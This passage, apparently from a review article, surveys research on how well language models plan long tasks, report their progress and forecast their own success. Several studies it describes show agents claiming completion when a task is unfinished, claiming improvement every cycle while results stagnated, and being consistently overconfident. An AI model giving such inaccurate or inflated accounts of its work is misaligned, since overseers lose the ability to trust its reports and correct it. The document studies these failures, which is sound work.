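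Lawsen (2025) replied within days, in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, that the experiment was at fault. River Crossing has no solution when there are six or more pairs and the boat holds three, yet Apple counted these cases as failures. In the Tower of Hanoi, models sometimes stopped listing moves and explained that the list would be too long. Several models almost always succeeded when asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, though Lawsen ran few trials.

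Apple's revised version drops the impossible crossings and the towers above 12 disks. The objection to the crossings was correct, but the output limit explains less than it seemed to. Lawsen's corrected estimate is that a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 or 13 disks, while most models failed before nine. Lawsen suggests that they chose to stop early. But Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks, which require 255 moves, the first illegal move typically came around move 40. Stopping early to save space would omit moves, so it doesn't explain the illegal ones.

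Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the output explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. It still began to fail at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, performance fell from four disks upward, and the pair often made legal moves back and forth without getting closer to the goal. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, let a model make each move through a tool and see the new position. This did not delay the collapse either.

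Among the crossings that have solutions, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved cases with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three. The larger boat allows a simple routine in which two pairs cross and one pair rows back, so nobody is apart from their own agent. The smaller boat forces the solver to split pairs and think ahead about who is left on each bank. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how much planning a puzzle requires.

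The Tower of Hanoi can also be solved by a routine, so models' failures on it may have more to do with executing steps than with planning. R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles. A constant error rate of 0.67% per move would produce that result and reduce success to about 3% at nine disks, which looks like a collapse. But a constant error rate doesn't fully explain the failures, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks than with ten. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports that two newer frontier models still collapsed on deep circuit problems without tools, but became much more stable when they could write and run code.

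### Frontier models against classical planners

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) go beyond the puzzles above by comparing language models with programs built for planning. They first published the work as *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* and later added Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from 2026.

The evaluation used 45 newly generated problems in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The new Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks and can need more than a thousand steps, compared with at most five blocks and 16 steps in PlanBench. Each language model had one attempt per problem and no tools, and a validator checked its plan. Each classical planner had 30 minutes on one processor core.

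| System | Solved, standard names (of 360) | Solved, disguised names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (classical) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

These results refute the general claim that language models cannot produce long valid plans. Several plans had more than 200 steps, and one by GPT-5 had 1,729. The older finding about disguised names is also out of date for the best model, which lost only 6% of its successes with such names. GPT-5 lost 26%, so some models still relied considerably on the meaning of words.

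Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it often recognised a disguised domain from its structure. For example, it identified Sokoban from the pushing of boxes around a grid. It may then have drawn on solutions from its training. But in the four domains that it never identified, it solved only seven fewer problems than it did when they had their standard names, so recognition cannot explain most of its success.

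Its lead over the best classical planner is small and uneven. In Rovers, where vehicles divide the work of collecting samples and sending data, it solved 16 of 45 problems, while LAMA solved 34. The language models also used far more computing power. The comparison covers only problems for which any valid plan will do. Corrêa and colleagues say that classical planners keep a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest plan.

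The model's method in Blocksworld limits what we can infer from its score. It often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from the bottom up. In the three-block case, this routine gives the shortest plan without any reasoning about how the two conditions interfere, because it avoids the conflict. Knowing such a routine is a real planning skill, but few large projects allow a team to undo everything and start again.

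### Whole plans and next steps

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests planning on tasks closer to what agents do. Its 4,209 cases, from 22 domains, use ordinary language, images and video, and the plans call for tools such as search or file programs. In 1,109 cases, the model has to write a complete plan before acting. In another 900, it receives the record of a partly completed task and proposes the next one to three actions. The remaining cases involve irrelevant tools, broken tools or impossible tasks. Another language model grades the plans against reference solutions, but a plan that differs from the reference can still pass if it would work.

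All 12 models were better at next steps than at whole plans. GPT-5 was right on 77.4% of next steps and 74.5% of whole plans, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 77.3% and 64.1%. The gap was much larger for the older GPT-4o, which scored 57.6% and 19.5%. The next-step and whole-plan tests contain different tasks, which could explain some of the gap, so the researchers also ran both kinds of test on the same 300 underlying samples. Models still did systematically worse at whole plans.

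The record in the next-step test already contains the early decisions, as the training examples did in the star-shaped puzzle. Accuracy also fell as models had to predict more actions ahead. A model can therefore look competent when asked for the next step and still be unable to plan the project from the beginning.

The benchmark also classifies the mistakes. A single answer can contain several, and the figures give the percentage of cases with each type.

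| Type of error | GPT-5, whole plan | GPT-5, next steps | GPT-4o, whole plan | GPT-4o, next steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding the goal | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 5.1 |
| Leaving out part of the task or stopping too soon | 2.9 | 0.8 | 33.5 | 2.7 |
| Breaking a stated constraint | 16.4 | 5.9 | 43.7 | 7.4 |
| Faulty logic, such as wrong order or a missing prerequisite | 6.3 | 16.3 | 36.4 | 31.3 |
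| Misusing a tool | 2.3 | 8.2 | 15.2 | 16.7 |
| Inventing facts or results | 3.8 | 0.0 | 9.3 | 2.1 |

In whole plans, both models nearly always understood what the user wanted. Their most common error was breaking a constraint stated in the instructions, which suggests they had trouble satisfying every condition throughout a long plan. GPT-5's whole plans omitted prerequisites or put steps in the wrong order, the errors most like the one in the three-block case, much less often than GPT-4o's did.

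Irrelevant tools also lowered scores more on whole plans than on next steps. When the researchers added tools that looked similar to the right ones but did not help, GPT-5's score fell from 77.3% to 55.4% on a subset of whole-plan cases and from 85.3% to 78.7% on next steps. An early mistake in a whole plan can spoil everything after it, while the next-step test corrects earlier mistakes before each question.

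Better plans also improved execution only modestly. Sun and colleagues had a critic model diagnose the faults in a plan and let the planning model revise it before carrying it out. On a set of customer-service tasks, this raised the share of GPT-4o's plans judged correct from 35.0% to 65.5%, but the average reward for the completed tasks rose only from 0.56 to 0.63. Writing a plan before acting did not always help, and it lowered one model's score on another set of tasks from 80.7 to 79.1.

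The 12 models date from 2025 or earlier. *Embo-Harness* (2026) tested newer ones and found that a separate step for splitting robot tasks into subtasks took more time and brought no improvement. For such tasks, current GPT models may already do the necessary planning as they act.

### Recognising a goal from the steps

Gusmão and colleagues studied the reverse of planning, in which models read a list of actions that someone had taken and chose the most likely goal from an average of about 14 candidates. This is related to judging progress, since both tasks require a sense of what an action is for.

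One study compared four language models with a program that uses landmarks, which are actions that every plan for a given goal must include. If blocks A, B and C start on the table and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C, stacking B on C is a landmark. The program computes the share of each goal's landmarks that have already occurred and picks the goal with the highest share.

GPT-4o was right in 44.3% of cases when it saw only 10% of the actions and in 44.8% when it saw them all, so the extra evidence hardly helped. GPT-5.4 rose from 47.3% to 78.5%, and GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, rose from 67.3% to 96.9%. The landmark program rose from 44.8% to 98.8%. An answer counted as right if the true goal was among those the system ranked joint first. This inflated GPT-OSS-20B's score at the 10% stage, when it ranked almost five goals joint first on average.

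Some of GPT-5.4's mistakes look like failures to track the situation. In one case, it had the complete list of actions and still got the final stack of ten blocks wrong. In the hardest domain, where the complete lists averaged 52 actions, it identified the goal only 53.6% of the time. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that the models have domain knowledge but have difficulty combining a growing series of observations.

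The amount of reasoning could explain much of the difference between models. GPT-OSS used about 11,500 tokens per problem and GPT-5.4 about 3,300. The prompt also asked for scores before an explanation, so a model could not use that explanation to decide its scores. GPT-5.4 might have done much better if it had reasoned more before giving scores, and the researchers list testing that order as future work.

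### Preconditions that nobody has written down

In all the PDDL tests, someone else has already decided which facts matter. The domain file names every object, action and precondition, and nothing outside it can affect the plan. In *EvoPlan* (2026), a classical planner in a simulated household solved all 59 tasks whose goals used terms from its domain file. It solved none of the 75 tasks that involved heating, cleaning or cooling something, because the file had no terms matching those goals. A system built around a language model solved 98.5% of all the tasks, because general knowledge about kitchens was enough to make up for the missing terms.

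Language models are also good at turning an informal request into a formal goal. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six models on goals written by video game testers, and each model was right more than 92% of the time. Some errors came from ambiguous wording, and others from things the domain description could not express. But the game's domain description already existed, so the models only had to translate goals into it and did not have to discover how the game worked.

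The hospital project has no such description. Suppose somebody writes one with an action called "start the discharge routine", whose preconditions are management approval and nurse training. A planner would immediately find the plan of getting approval, training the nurses and starting the routine, and the validator would accept it. On the ward, the plan could still fail because the pharmacy cannot check medicines before the afternoon, or because most patients leave at the hour when the fewest nurses are on duty. A pharmacist knows the first fact and a ward manager knows the second, and ordering the steps is easy once both facts are in the description.

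The same applies to conflicts between goals. If the hospital also wants beds free by noon, staff will have less time to teach patients about their medicines before they leave. This resembles the three-block case, in which achieving one condition spoils another. Anyone can find the conflict in Blocksworld by working through the rules, but finding it in the hospital requires knowing that both goals need the same hour of a nurse's morning. The effects of the hospital's actions are also uncertain, since none guarantees that fewer patients will return.

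The closest evidence on unstated conditions comes from the impossible tasks in the Agent Planning Benchmark. GPT-5 correctly declined 80% of the tasks with contradictory instructions, but only 40% of those that lacked necessary information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 72% and 19%, respectively. When information was missing, models often made an assumption and kept planning. An agent that did this in the hospital would produce a complete, orderly plan that assumed the nurses had the time. Plans for real research projects carry the same risk, because much of what can stop an experiment is missing from its description.

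## Reporting progress and predicting success

An agent can recover from a wrong assumption in its plan if it notices in time that the work is going badly. In many systems, only the agent checks for this during the run. The harness uses a signal from the model after each turn to decide whether to continue, so a mistaken progress report can end a run too early or keep a useless one going.

*The Unreliable Progress Bar* surveys 17 widely used frameworks for building agents. In 13 of them, the normal stopping rule depends on something the model generates. CAMEL looks for a fixed phrase in the text, the kits from OpenAI and Anthropic stop when the model replies without requesting a tool, and smolagents waits for the model to call a special final-answer tool. Three frameworks stop based on their own records or a fixed limit, and the documentation for one was unclear. The researchers picked the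 17 by hand, so the share may differ among agents in general. A run can also end wrongly without the model making a false claim. In OpenHands, a coding agent, a text-only reply sets the run's status to finished, even if the model stopped halfway through the task. The software has a separate status for being stuck.

A progress report can name the current stage of the work, estimate how much work remains, or estimate the probability of success. In the hospital project, an agent might correctly report that the new discharge routine has started on two of ten wards but not know how long the other eight will take. It might also correctly estimate that three weeks of training remain but fail to see that the routine will not reduce readmissions. A test of one of these abilities is therefore weak evidence about the others.

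### Naming the stage of a task

*The Unreliable Progress Bar* tested stage reports on τ²-bench, a public benchmark in which an agent handles requests from a simulated customer, such as fixing a phone connection. It added one instruction, which required the agent to end every message to the customer with a tag. The tag was NEEDS_INFO while the agent was gathering information, READY when it was about to act but had not yet changed anything, POST_OBS when it had changed something but the task was unfinished, and COMPLETED when nothing remained to be done.

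A program determined the true stage before looking at the model's tag. It replayed the conversation up to that message in a fresh copy of the simulated environment and read the resulting state. If nothing had changed, the program accepted either NEEDS_INFO or READY, because the environment does not show what the agent still needs to know. If something had changed, the correct tag was POST_OBS until the benchmark's own success tests passed. In 20 of the 114 telecom tasks, the agent also had to transfer the customer to a human before the task counted as complete.

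Four of the eleven models that ran all the telecom tasks left out the tag in about 90% or more of the messages that required one. The other seven included it in at least 93% of those messages. The table gives the percentage of correct tags for five of these seven, with the OpenAI models in order of release.

| Model | Before acting | Mid-task | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6 | 5.8 | 88.9 |
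| GPT-5.5 | 99.4 | 11.5 | 87.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5 | 42.3 | 67.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6 | 100.0 | 48.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.6 | 74.1 | 63.8 |

The scores for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra depend on how their output is parsed. GPT-6 Astra wrapped every reply in JSON, a data format, so it scored zero at every stage when the tags were read strictly. The researchers removed the wrapper before calculating the figures above. A harness that required the exact format would have received no usable report from GPT-6 Astra, which had the best mid-task score.

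When the older models were wrong mid-task, they mostly reported a stage they had already passed. Among the five models that did worst in the middle of tasks, 82 to 90% of the readable but wrong mid-task tags named a stage before the first action, and the rest claimed completion too early. A harness that received an outdated tag would usually have continued the task, which was the right decision. Accuracy also fell during the middle of the task. Claude Sonnet 5 was right at 30.5% of checkpoints in the first fifth of this period and 5.1% in the last. In two thirds of the trajectories with at least two mid-task reports, GPT-5.5 got every one of them wrong. It still solved the task in one run where both of its mid-task tags were wrong.

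The wording of the tags may explain part of this. In ordinary English, a model about to take its third step is "ready" to act, but the instructions reserved that tag for the time before any change. GPT-6 Astra was wrong at 70 of 135 checkpoints after completion, and these errors suggest a similar problem. In 18 of the 70, it had handed the customer to a human, and in 42 others the customer had not yet confirmed that the repair worked. Many support workers would also leave such a case open. The researchers detected confirmations by keyword search, and they do not claim to have shown that caution caused the errors.

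False claims of completion are rarer in these results but more harmful. The benchmark also has a mode without a customer, in which the agent ends the run by calling a tool named "done". In one such run, a GPT model measured a connection speed of 27.5 megabits per second, when the task required at least 200. It called the tool anyway, which ended the run with the repair unfinished. In this mode, 63 of GPT-4.1's 114 runs and 30 of GPT-5.5's scored zero. A score of zero does not prove that the model falsely claimed completion, and nobody has counted how many of these runs included such a claim.

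### Knowing the stage and reporting it

The same researchers built StageIF because a tester cannot choose when a report comes due in a natural conversation. StageIF gives the model a scripted history and fixes the correct answer before the model replies. In one example, a user asks the agent to move a meeting and notify the participants. Once the meeting has moved, the model should use a tag to report that work remains. It can fail by omitting the tag, sending the notifications instead of reporting, breaking the tag's format or naming the wrong stage. Of these errors, only naming the wrong stage is clear evidence that the model misjudged its progress.

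The main test used 12 scenarios about scheduling and customer support, each with four points where the model had to report and one where it had to act without reporting. Six of the seven models did significantly worse before the end of the task than at the end, by 29 to 89 percentage points. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B reported correctly on 97.9% of finished tasks, but at only 1.2% of the points where it was ready to act and 2.9% of those after the first step. GPT-5.5 was the exception, reporting correctly 34% to 58% of the time throughout.

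Most of these failures came from missing tags and from models that went ahead with the next action. Wrong stage names accounted for 13.6 percentage points after the first action and less than two at the other points. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* also describes several attempts to repair the reports:

- Stating the true stage in the prompt barely narrowed the gap, so most of the missing reports cannot be due to a model not knowing the stage.
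- A reminder at the end of the prompt raised accuracy by at most 9.3 points. It reduced missing tags but did not stop models from acting when they should have reported.
- Letting models reason first changed their mid-task accuracy by between −12.5 and +7.5 points, depending on the model.
- When the only tag due was one on the final reply, models supplied it 99% of the time, so they could follow a tagging instruction in principle.

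Asking directly for the stage worked better when a model had failed to report it. Models named the right stage in 98% of 2,654 such requests, although the right answer was always that the agent still needed information. But when a model had wrongly reported completion, asking again produced the same wrong answer in all 820 cases.

Models were also more likely to report completion when they had nothing left to do themselves. The researchers removed the tool for the unfinished step and added a note that another system would handle it. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, although the user's task was no further along. The models may have taken "completed" to mean that their own share of the work was done. An agent in the hospital could make the same mistake if it handed the routine to the nurses and reported the project finished.

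These failures matter in practice, though the evidence does not isolate their effect. Eight models completed 40.8% of tasks in a harness that required a tag in every text reply, and 53.8% in one that stopped when the model called no tool. The first harness ended 22.7% of runs because a tag was missing and only 1.6% because the model claimed completion prematurely. But only the first harness gave the models reporting instructions, which may have changed how they worked.

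The results do not establish what a model represents internally about its task. A wrong or missing tag can come from a formatting habit or a different interpretation of the label, and a model may represent the stage correctly and still omit the tag. Later stages also come when the conversation is longer, so StageIF cannot show whether the stage or the length makes the reports worse.

### Claims of improvement without fixed stages

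Many goals have no list of stages, so a report has to estimate how far the work has come. Such estimates are hard to score because most tasks have no agreed amount of remaining work at each point. In 2024, Bishop and colleagues asked an agent that operates apps to estimate its progress at every step, as *The Unreliable Progress Bar* recounts. Human annotators agreed with 87.4% of its estimates on a set of 40 tasks, but these tasks were short and had a visible screen. ProgressCompass found that models lost track when the current view did not show what had already happened.

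Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, studied an agent whose goal, getting more people to sign up for a service, has no natural end. The agent edited the web page and the signup steps in six cycles per run. In each cycle it made a change and claimed that it would help, and an evaluator decided whether to keep the change. A simulator that the agent could not access calculated how many of a fixed group of artificial users would sign up, based on four properties of the site: a clear signup button, the size of the page, the number of steps and the length of the text.

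The experiment compared three evaluators. The first accepted any change the agent claimed was an improvement. The second was a stronger model that read the files and the changes, and was told to reject a change unless the evidence supported it. The third accepted a change only if signups rose in the simulator. Each figure is an average over three runs, and the original site had 33.3 signups.

| Evaluator | Accepted changes that did not help | Best signups reached | Signups at the end |
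|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own claim | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The simulator | 0% (by design) | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but signups stayed the same or fell in 56% of them. Because the claim never varied, it gave the harness no information. In one run, the agent raised signups from 33 to 104 in three cycles by removing steps and adding a clear button. It then added praise from customers, an email field and a testimonial, and signups fell to 91, but the harness recorded six improvements in a row.

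The stronger model accepted 40% of the changes that did not help and rejected 37.5% of those that did. On a second task, where success meant meeting five requirements anyone could check in the files, it accepted no useless changes. Its errors on the first task therefore seem to come more from a lack of information about the users than from an inability to judge changes. The harness that relied on the agent's own claims did badly on the second task too, where half of the changes it accepted achieved nothing.

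Park and Choi wrote the simulator's rules themselves, so a human expert without access to the simulator would also have had to guess. They cite experiments on real websites in which about two thirds of the ideas that experts found plausible failed to improve the measured result. By that standard, a 56% failure rate is unremarkable, and the problem is that the agent claimed success every time. The simulator is also a crude measure. It counted removing email verification as an improvement, while the stronger model's output included the objection that this would only add unverified signups. With one agent model and three runs per evaluator, the difference between 56% and 44% could be due to chance.

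The two researchers had seen a similar pattern in a real web service, where an agent worked for about six weeks over 61 cycles. The harness accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated, while signups and payments stayed flat or at zero. Because the harness rewarded new analysis, even the agent's recognition that the project had stalled could count as progress. This is a single case without a comparison, but it resembles what could happen in the hospital if management asked for weekly findings and did not look at readmissions.

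### Calibration and discrimination

An agent that claims improvement is making a prediction without giving a probability. If it gives probabilities, testers can check how well they match outcomes. Forecasts are calibrated if events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. An agent is overconfident if its average forecast is higher than its success rate.

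Suppose two agents attempt the same ten tasks and complete the same four. Agent A forecasts a 40% chance of success for every task. Its forecasts are perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which tasks to attempt. Agent B forecasts 90% for the four tasks it completes and 70% for the six it fails. Its average forecast is 78%, far above its 40% success rate, but its discrimination, or ability to tell successes from failures, is perfect because it gave every success a higher forecast than every failure. AUROC, which was used for the hospital's prediction model, measures discrimination. It would be 1 for agent B and 0.5 for agent A.

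The Brier score combines the two qualities. It is the average squared difference between the forecast p and the outcome y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so lower scores are better:

$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Agent A scores 0.24 and agent B about 0.30, but agent B's forecasts would be much more useful to anyone who knew to subtract from them. An agent that always forecast 50% would score 0.25 on any set of tasks.

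### Forecasts before, during and after a task

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, collected forecasts of success on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a solution typically changes several files. The forecasts came from a second agent built on the same model as the one attempting the tasks. It saw only the task and the existing code before the attempt, the trajectory so far during the attempt, and the finished solution afterwards. In another condition, it was instructed to look for bugs before giving a number. The table gives average forecasts and the actual success rate, in percent.

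| Model | Before | 25% done | 50% done | 75% done | After | After a search for bugs | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 70 | 67 | 63 | 47 | 73 | 61 | 35 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99 | 87 | 80 | 67 | 77 | 62 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64 | 58 | 37 | 17 | 61 | 47 | 27 |

Because the tasks were the same throughout, calibrated forecasts for GPT-5.2-Codex would have averaged 35% in every column. Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast fell from 64% to 17% during the work and rose back to 61% once there was a finished solution to look at. These changes seem to reflect how unfinished and finished code look more than how likely the code was to be correct.

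The forecasts also did little to separate successes from failures. AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.64 before the attempt and between 0.51 and 0.58 afterwards. The earlier forecasts were slightly better for all three models despite using less information, though 100 tasks are too few to be sure. In one task, the agent first gave a 45% chance of success because a solver would need to know an obscure setting. It raised the estimate to 82% after seeing a plausible solution, but the solution failed. Claude Opus 4.5's confidence fell during 97% of its tasks, but by about the same amount whether the task later succeeded or failed.

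All the forecasts made before or after the attempt had worse Brier scores than always answering 50%, which scores 0.25. The best score was 0.26, for Claude Opus 4.5 when it was told to look for bugs. That instruction helped in some cases. For example, a reviewer without it gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of success, while a reviewer with it noticed that another part of the program would still drop the new field, and gave the fix 25%. But the instruction lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts by almost the same amount for good and bad solutions. A simple formula fitted to past results, which converts each forecast into an observed success rate, corrected this model's calibration much better. The formula can't improve discrimination, because it leaves the order of the forecasts unchanged.

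In a smaller comparison on 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini gave forecasts that were too high for both their own and each other's solutions, so a bias toward a model's own work does not explain the overconfidence. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own solutions more highly than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT-5.2-Codex's solutions more highly than its own. The forecasting agent could read files but could not run the code or its tests, so the results may understate what a working agent could learn about its own solution.

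In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had ten models attempt 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an easier set of programming problems, and estimate their own chance of success after every tool call. All ten were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became substantially less so. The thinking models' estimates were no better than those of the other models.

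The Sonnet models got better at telling successes from failures early in a run, but this ability later disappeared. Their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they would eventually solve, then their confidence on the failing tasks slowly caught up. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling successes from failures after the task than after the first step.

Average confidence rose during the work in the Sonnet models and fell in the models that Kaddour and colleagues tested. The tasks, models and questions all differed. Kaddour's team asked a separate agent to consider signs of confusion in another agent's record, which may have encouraged doubt. Anyone who wants to rely on such a number would first have to test it with the same prompt and harness.

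Overconfidence also depends on task difficulty. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of research on models' knowledge of their own abilities, finds that smaller models are generally overconfident and larger ones are overconfident mainly on hard tasks. A model that predicts about a 75% chance of success on every task will look overconfident on SWE-bench Pro and too cautious on tasks it nearly always solves. Neither Kaddour's team nor Barkan's compared models with people, though Barkan and colleagues cite research on trivia and hand-drawn pictures in which models distinguished what they knew from what they didn't at least as well as people did. Newer models have since replaced the ones in both studies, and the numbers may not hold for them, given how much GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra differed in naming stages.

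### Acting on a forecast

In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested whether bad forecasts lead to bad decisions. They offered each model a series of nine contracts for small programming tasks. The model could decline a contract or accept it, and it gained a dollar for success and lost one for failure. With a probability of success p, accepting is worth

$$p\cdot 1-(1-p)\cdot 1=2p-1$$

dollars on average, so a model that only wants to maximise its expected profit should accept whenever p is above one half. The researchers chose contracts so that each model could complete about half of them. Accepting everything would therefore earn nothing on average, while perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per contract.

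Allowing for some risk aversion, the models' decisions were roughly consistent with their own forecasts, but the forecasts themselves were the main weakness. GPT-4.1 remained almost as confident after repeated failures as at the start and made about zero profit. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose. This caution was profitable because the model was already good enough at telling which tasks it could do, although it did not get better at this. Every model's average forecast stayed above 50% even after it had seen itself fail half the time.

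Sonnet 3.5 could adjust because each contract produced a result within minutes. The formula that corrected GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts also needs a record of many finished tasks. The hospital project produces one final result after seven months, so an agent that gives it a 70% chance of success in month three has no comparable outcomes from which to learn that its 70% forecasts come true only about 35% of the time.

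## Finding mistakes and deciding when the work is done

An agent's mistakes often leave traces long before a project ends. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* gives the example of an agent that analyses a database. Early in the run, it builds a table without filtering out deleted records. All its later queries use that table and run without an error message, so every step looks normal even though the totals are too high. The agent might still notice that a total disagrees with a known figure, but it would then have to trace the discrepancy to the table, rebuild the table and repeat the queries.

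### What happens after the first mistake

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) traced mistakes through 2,518 agent trajectories. Agents solved tasks by typing commands into a terminal in 1,851 of these (the paper calls this computer use), repaired software in 565, and analysed biological data in 102. The software and terminal runs came from 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

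Two annotators independently looked for the first mistake in each run. A step counted as a mistake if the agent's decision was wrong given the evidence it had at the time and led away from a solution. The annotators agreed fairly well on the first mistake (a kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), and a third annotator settled most disagreements. For the software and terminal runs, the team also verified a label for every step. Language models then sorted the 6,967 mistakes in these runs into ten families and judged whether each was a new fault or a consequence of an earlier one. Both judges were Gemini models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between people. The table shows percentages for eight of the families.

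| Family of mistake | Share of all mistakes | Share of the family that were new faults |
|---|---|---|
| Action, such as an invalid command | 45.1 | 35 |
| Planning and strategy | 24.0 | 46 |
| Reasoning, such as a false assumption | 10.8 | 69 |
| Tools and environment | 6.9 | 75 |
| Metacognition, such as misjudging progress | 4.3 | 19 |
| Termination, such as stopping too early | 2.7 | 62 |
| Verification and testing | 2.6 | 43 |
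| Memory and context | 1.2 | 74 |

Faulty actions are the most common mistakes, but an agent's first mistake is more often in reasoning or planning. Faulty actions made up 45% of all mistakes but only 24% of first mistakes, while reasoning and planning made up 35% of all mistakes and 46% of first ones. For example, an agent that wrongly believes a program is installed may issue ten invalid commands as a result. Training the agent to avoid the most frequent kind of error would not correct the false belief.

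The table leaves out most of what an observer would call poor judgment, because it doesn't count failing to notice an earlier mistake as a new mistake. Misjudged progress therefore seems rare in the table, but this doesn't show that agents judge progress well.

In 69.5% of the runs that contained a mistake, the agent did not solve the task. In 38.5%, its written reasoning never acknowledged that anything had gone wrong. Agents that noticed a mistake had usually received an error message. Without one, they caught the mistake in about one run in seven.

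Mistakes also came in clusters. In the software runs, agents got a step wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In the terminal runs, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Rahman and colleagues take this to mean that one error leads to the next, which must often be true. But the calculation combines easy and hard tasks, and an agent given a task that is too hard for it would make many errors in a row even if none of them caused another.

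About 84% of the failed software and terminal runs ended on a step that looked correct, but this includes runs in which the annotators found no mistake, which end on a correct step by definition. Excluding those, the paper's numbers imply that roughly 41% of failed software runs and 78% of failed terminal runs ended this way. Runs with no identifiable mistake account for 43% of all failures, and a method that looks for the first mistake can't help with them.

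### Noticing a mistake and repairing it

Software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases, yet they solved 72% of those tasks. Terminal agents usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19%. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. A software agent can run a project's tests to find out that something is wrong and to confirm that a repair worked. In a terminal, an error message may show that a command failed without indicating what would work.

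Agents that noticed a mistake recovered about as often as those that did not, which suggests that noticing is not enough. In software, 76% of both groups recovered, and in terminal tasks, 18% of those that noticed recovered, compared with 16% of those that did not. (The 76% is higher than the overall 72%, presumably because judges could assess only runs with visible reasoning.) When the researchers combined all the domains, agents that noticed appeared to recover less often, but only because most of the noticing happened in terminal tasks, where few agents recovered anyway.

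An agent can therefore know that its work has gone wrong but not how to fix it. Another can succeed even if it can't judge its own work, because test results guide it toward a working solution. In the hospital project, an agent would learn at once that the nurses had refused the new routine, but it would not learn from their refusal which change might persuade them.

The feedback explanation is plausible but untested, since nobody gave the same agents the same tasks with and without tests. The terminal tasks may have been harder. The paper is a draft with placeholders for unfinished analyses, and it describes its findings on recovery and domain differences as directional.

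### Why longer tasks produce more failures

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* attributes failure on longer tasks mainly to planning and memory. It sorts failed runs from four domains (websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots) into seven categories, and one run can belong to several. In one category, catastrophic forgetting, instructions are still in the context but no longer affect what the agent does. For example, an agent looking for new products sets the right filter, browses many pages and then puts a refurbished item in the basket.

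Rahman and colleagues, by contrast, attribute only 1.2% of mistakes to memory. Part of the disagreement is about classification. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* places 27.5% of failures in a group that combines memory limits, forgetting and false assumptions, while Rahman's team counts false assumptions as reasoning errors. The studies also seem to disagree about whether the mix of failures changes with length. One reports a shift toward planning and memory failures as tasks get longer, and the other finds that roughly the same types of failure dominate early and late in a run. Both could be right, because the last third of a short task is not the same as a long task.

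*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* also concludes that stronger models alone are unlikely to remove the main causes of failure. But its tests of task length compared only two models of the same generation, so they cannot show how those causes change as models improve.

In *Staying on Task*, Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg (2026) isolated a simpler failure, losing one's place. They gave open-weight models long lists of small jobs, such as adding the numbers on each line or sorting a few identifiers, and asked for every result. As the combined input and output grew from about 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, accuracy fell by 62.8% on average across seven models. The best model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, went from 90.9% of the results correct to 55.4%. At the longest setting, it completed 41 of 240 documents without an error.

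Many of the wrong answers still had the right form. In the sorting task, models kept writing properly sorted lists well after they had stopped copying the right identifiers from the input. Someone who looked only at the output would see nothing wrong, much as with the database totals. Without line numbers, accuracy on long sorting tasks fell by 64.3%, although the scoring exaggerates the drop because one skipped line puts every later answer in the wrong position. Willette and colleagues recommend labelling records, saving results in chunks and splitting the work into smaller units.

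The experiment didn't test recovery, and the researchers turned reasoning off or set it to its lowest level. Sinha and colleagues found that written reasoning greatly extended how long models could keep a running total, so these figures probably understate what the same models could do with reasoning.

### Checking one's own answer

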